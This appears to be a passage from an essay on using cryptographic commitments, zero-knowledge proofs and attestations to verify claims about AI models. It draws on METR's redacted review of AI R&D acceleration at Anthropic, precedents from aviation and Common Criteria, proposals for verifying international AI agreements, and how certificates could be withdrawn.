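METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran into the secrecy problem in autumn 2026. Anthropic gave it internal data so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers accelerate.

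Secrecy had already affected what the public knew. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a considerable speed-up from AI, but one of less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed low catastrophic risks, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

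Could certificates have let the public learn more without revealing the secrets? *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training metrics, computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts and interviews with staff.

The benchmark scores are the best case. METR's main analysis used an index that combines many benchmarks into one number, and found that Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A certificate for such a figure could work like this:

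1. The developer commits to each model's weights on the day its staff start using the model, and puts the commitment in a public log.
2. An attestation or a proof links each committed model to its benchmark scores, which stay secret.
3. A public program fits one line to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores after it, and divides the second slope by the first.
4. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the program, run on the committed scores and dates, gave the published ratio.

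If the scores had risen by 14 points a year and then by 27, readers would learn the ratio, 1.93, but not any individual score. The last step takes very little computation because it only fits two lines. The second step takes far more, but METR would have benefited from it too. Brinsa reports that METR worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models itself. The first step has to happen at the time, since a commitment published today doesn't prove that a model existed in 2024.

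Even then, the developer could leave a model out, because a proof about twelve committed models is valid whether or not a thirteenth exists. The analysis also depends on assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about this gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic could have proved any of those ratios, and a correct certificate would have misled a reader who saw only one.

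Proof systems cannot help with other evidence. METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up, but this was a subjective judgement, not the output of a program. In informal polls, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. One could prove that the votes average 12, but this would not show whether the staff's estimates are accurate.

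A zero-knowledge proof hides the data but reveals the claim being proved. METR says some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. If competitors could learn something just from knowing that Anthropic tracks a certain number, publishing a formal statement about that number would reveal the secret.

In November, a committee of the UK Parliament asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). A cryptographic commitment, a much simpler tool, would help here. If METR had published one for the full report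 in November, the committee could check in seconds that any copy it received was complete and unaltered.

### Regulators that already accept proofs

Aviation regulators have accepted proofs in place of some tests for years. Airliner software normally follows a standard called DO-178C, which sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could cause a crash. DO-333, a 2011 supplement, lets a manufacturer meet some of these objectives with formal analysis instead of reviews or tests, provided the method is sound and the manufacturer justifies every assumption. The manufacturer still has to run some tests on the real hardware, because a proof about a program doesn't cover faults in the chip.

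Airbus started using formal proofs before the supplement existed. In 2003 an analyser called Astrée proved that the A340's primary flight control software was free of run-time errors such as division by zero. The software had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 80 minutes on a PC, though researchers had spent about two years building an analyser precise enough for this code. For parts of the A380's software, Airbus replaced tests of individual functions with proofs that each function met its specification. Most aviation software still relies on testing and review.

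Certificates would fit well with a rule in DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. If a tool replaces a required check and nobody verifies the tool's output, the manufacturer has to show that the tool is reliable. If the tool produced a checkable proof, the manufacturer would have to show this only for the small program that checks the proof. But DO-178C is hard to apply to neural networks, because engineers are supposed to trace each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can do that for a weight. In 2023 the EU's aviation safety agency and Collins Aerospace studied formal methods for a network that estimates the remaining life of a bearing, but this was research, not an approval.

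The Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of IT products, has seven levels of assurance. The highest requires a formal model of the product's security policy and a proof that the design follows it, but no proof about the code. Only a few products have reached it. One is the Fox DataDiode, a device which lets data flow between two networks in one direction only and has a very short specification. According to the standard, the highest level is practical only for products with tightly focused security functions.

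Proofs about code used to take a huge amount of work. *seL4* (Gerwin Klein and colleagues, 2009) reported about 20 person-years on the proof for an operating system kernel of 8,700 lines. AI could now do much of that work, so the amount of work will probably matter less than it did. Whether other countries recognise the proof may matter more. Since 2014 the roughly 30 countries in the main international agreement on Common Criteria have automatically recognised most of each other's certificates only up to the second level, so one government's laboratory need not accept a proof that satisfied another's, even if the two countries are allies.

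### Agreements between rival states

An auditor that one government appoints is of little use to a rival government. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues examined how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover even that work.

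Their central proposal resembles an attestable audit between states:

1. Hardware in each data centre records commitments to the code, weights and data that it processes.
2. The state under inspection later sends the real data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and both sides guard.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments.
4. The other state runs its tests on the data, and only the results leave the building.

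The commitments could come from the attestation features that some AI chips already have, or from separate devices that record all network traffic. The separate devices are easier to trust. Nobody can verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival can't be sure it has no hidden functions, whereas a network device can use older technology that both sides can inspect or manufacture together. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months of focused work to design and install, compared with several years for new features on AI chips, but they say the cost and difficulty of using them at scale are still unknown. Running both systems side by side would force a cheater to defeat two unrelated kinds of hardware.

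This would supply evidence about undeclared runs, which proofs of training and inference do not provide. The devices would cover everything in a declared data centre, and states would look for undeclared ones with satellites and intelligence work. A small hidden site might still escape notice. The tests are also a risk, because a state could write an "evaluation" that smuggles out the other side's secrets. Harack and colleagues therefore want both sides to review the test code, and propose further research on how to show that a private test does only what its owner claims.

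They estimate that states could verify a joint research project today, and could verify rules on what data centres compute after five years of serious effort. On the same timescale, they give a "maybe" to agreements on detecting and responding to AI emergencies, and expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify. All of this depends on governments being willing to pay for the hardware and let rivals inspect it. "Impossible to fake" is too strong, because these systems rely on guarded buildings and inspected machines, but a cheat would need physical access and would risk getting caught.

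### Who writes the specifications

In the EU, formal specifications could enter legally required audits through technical standards. Under the AI Act, providers are presumed to meet the requirements if they follow the official European standards for them, which CEN and CENELEC write. A standard for medical imaging could define robustness precisely and allow a certificate as evidence of it. But committees work slowly, and delays in writing these standards were one of the Commission's reasons for postponing the rules.

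National AI institutes are better placed to hold secret tests and to notice when a specification has become outdated as models advance. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests leading models before release. It will publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to a ministerial answer of 3 December recorded in Reed and Elmore's *USA* (2026). The answer doesn't mention formal proofs.

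It would be sensible for a standards body to publish each formal statement with a plain explanation of what it leaves out, and for a public institute to maintain the reference checker. A second organisation should write its own checker from the same published rules. Harack and colleagues suggest bounties for people who find flaws in verification schemes, which would also be a cheap way to find flaws in a checker before a dishonest developer does. Auditors would decide which claims matter for a particular company and investigate everything that no certificate covers.

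### Withdrawing a certificate

A proof about a fixed set of weights remains correct after the developer updates the model, but it then concerns a model that nobody uses any more. Users' software will detect the change because the commitments no longer match. For frequent small updates, a regulator could allow a short grace period while the developer produces new certificates, but customers could be using an uncertified model in the meantime.

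The AI Act's own certificates are documents issued by a notified body. They last at most five years for regulated products and four for other high-risk systems, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw them. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. An expiry date also makes sense for a medical imaging model's test score, because patients and scanners change even if the network doesn't.

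A bug in a checker is harder to deal with, because it casts doubt on every certificate the checker has accepted. If the certificates are ordinary proofs, the maintainers can fix the bug and run the new checker on all of them. Rechecking a thousand certificates at three minutes each would take about two days on one computer, whereas no one can rerun a thousand human audits that way. The maintainers should recheck the certificates before they announce the bug, since others could learn from the announcement how to forge certificates.

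If the flaw is in the zero-knowledge protocol itself, rechecking the old files isn't enough. The developer has to produce new proofs, which it can do only if it still has the weights and the test data. The Illinois rule on keeping audit reports would not ensure this, because it covers the reports and not the evidence behind them.

Attestations are the most fragile. As Schnabl and colleagues note, each one identifies the software in the enclave, so users can reject any version with a known weakness. But if attackers have extracted a chip's signing key, a forged attestation looks the same as a genuine one. A public log can show which attestations existed before the weakness became known, but an attacker may have found it earlier, so the auditor has to repeat the test on sound hardware.

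If a specification is wrong, checkers will still accept the certificates based on it, because the proofs are still valid. Someone has to notice the mistake, perhaps after a certified network has harmed a patient, and a public body has to withdraw the specification. Each certificate should therefore name the version of the specification that it proves the network meets, and users' software should look up that version in a current public list. A hospital also needs to know in advance what happens if the version is suddenly withdrawn, since switching off its X-ray network could delay more diagnoses than the error would have affected.
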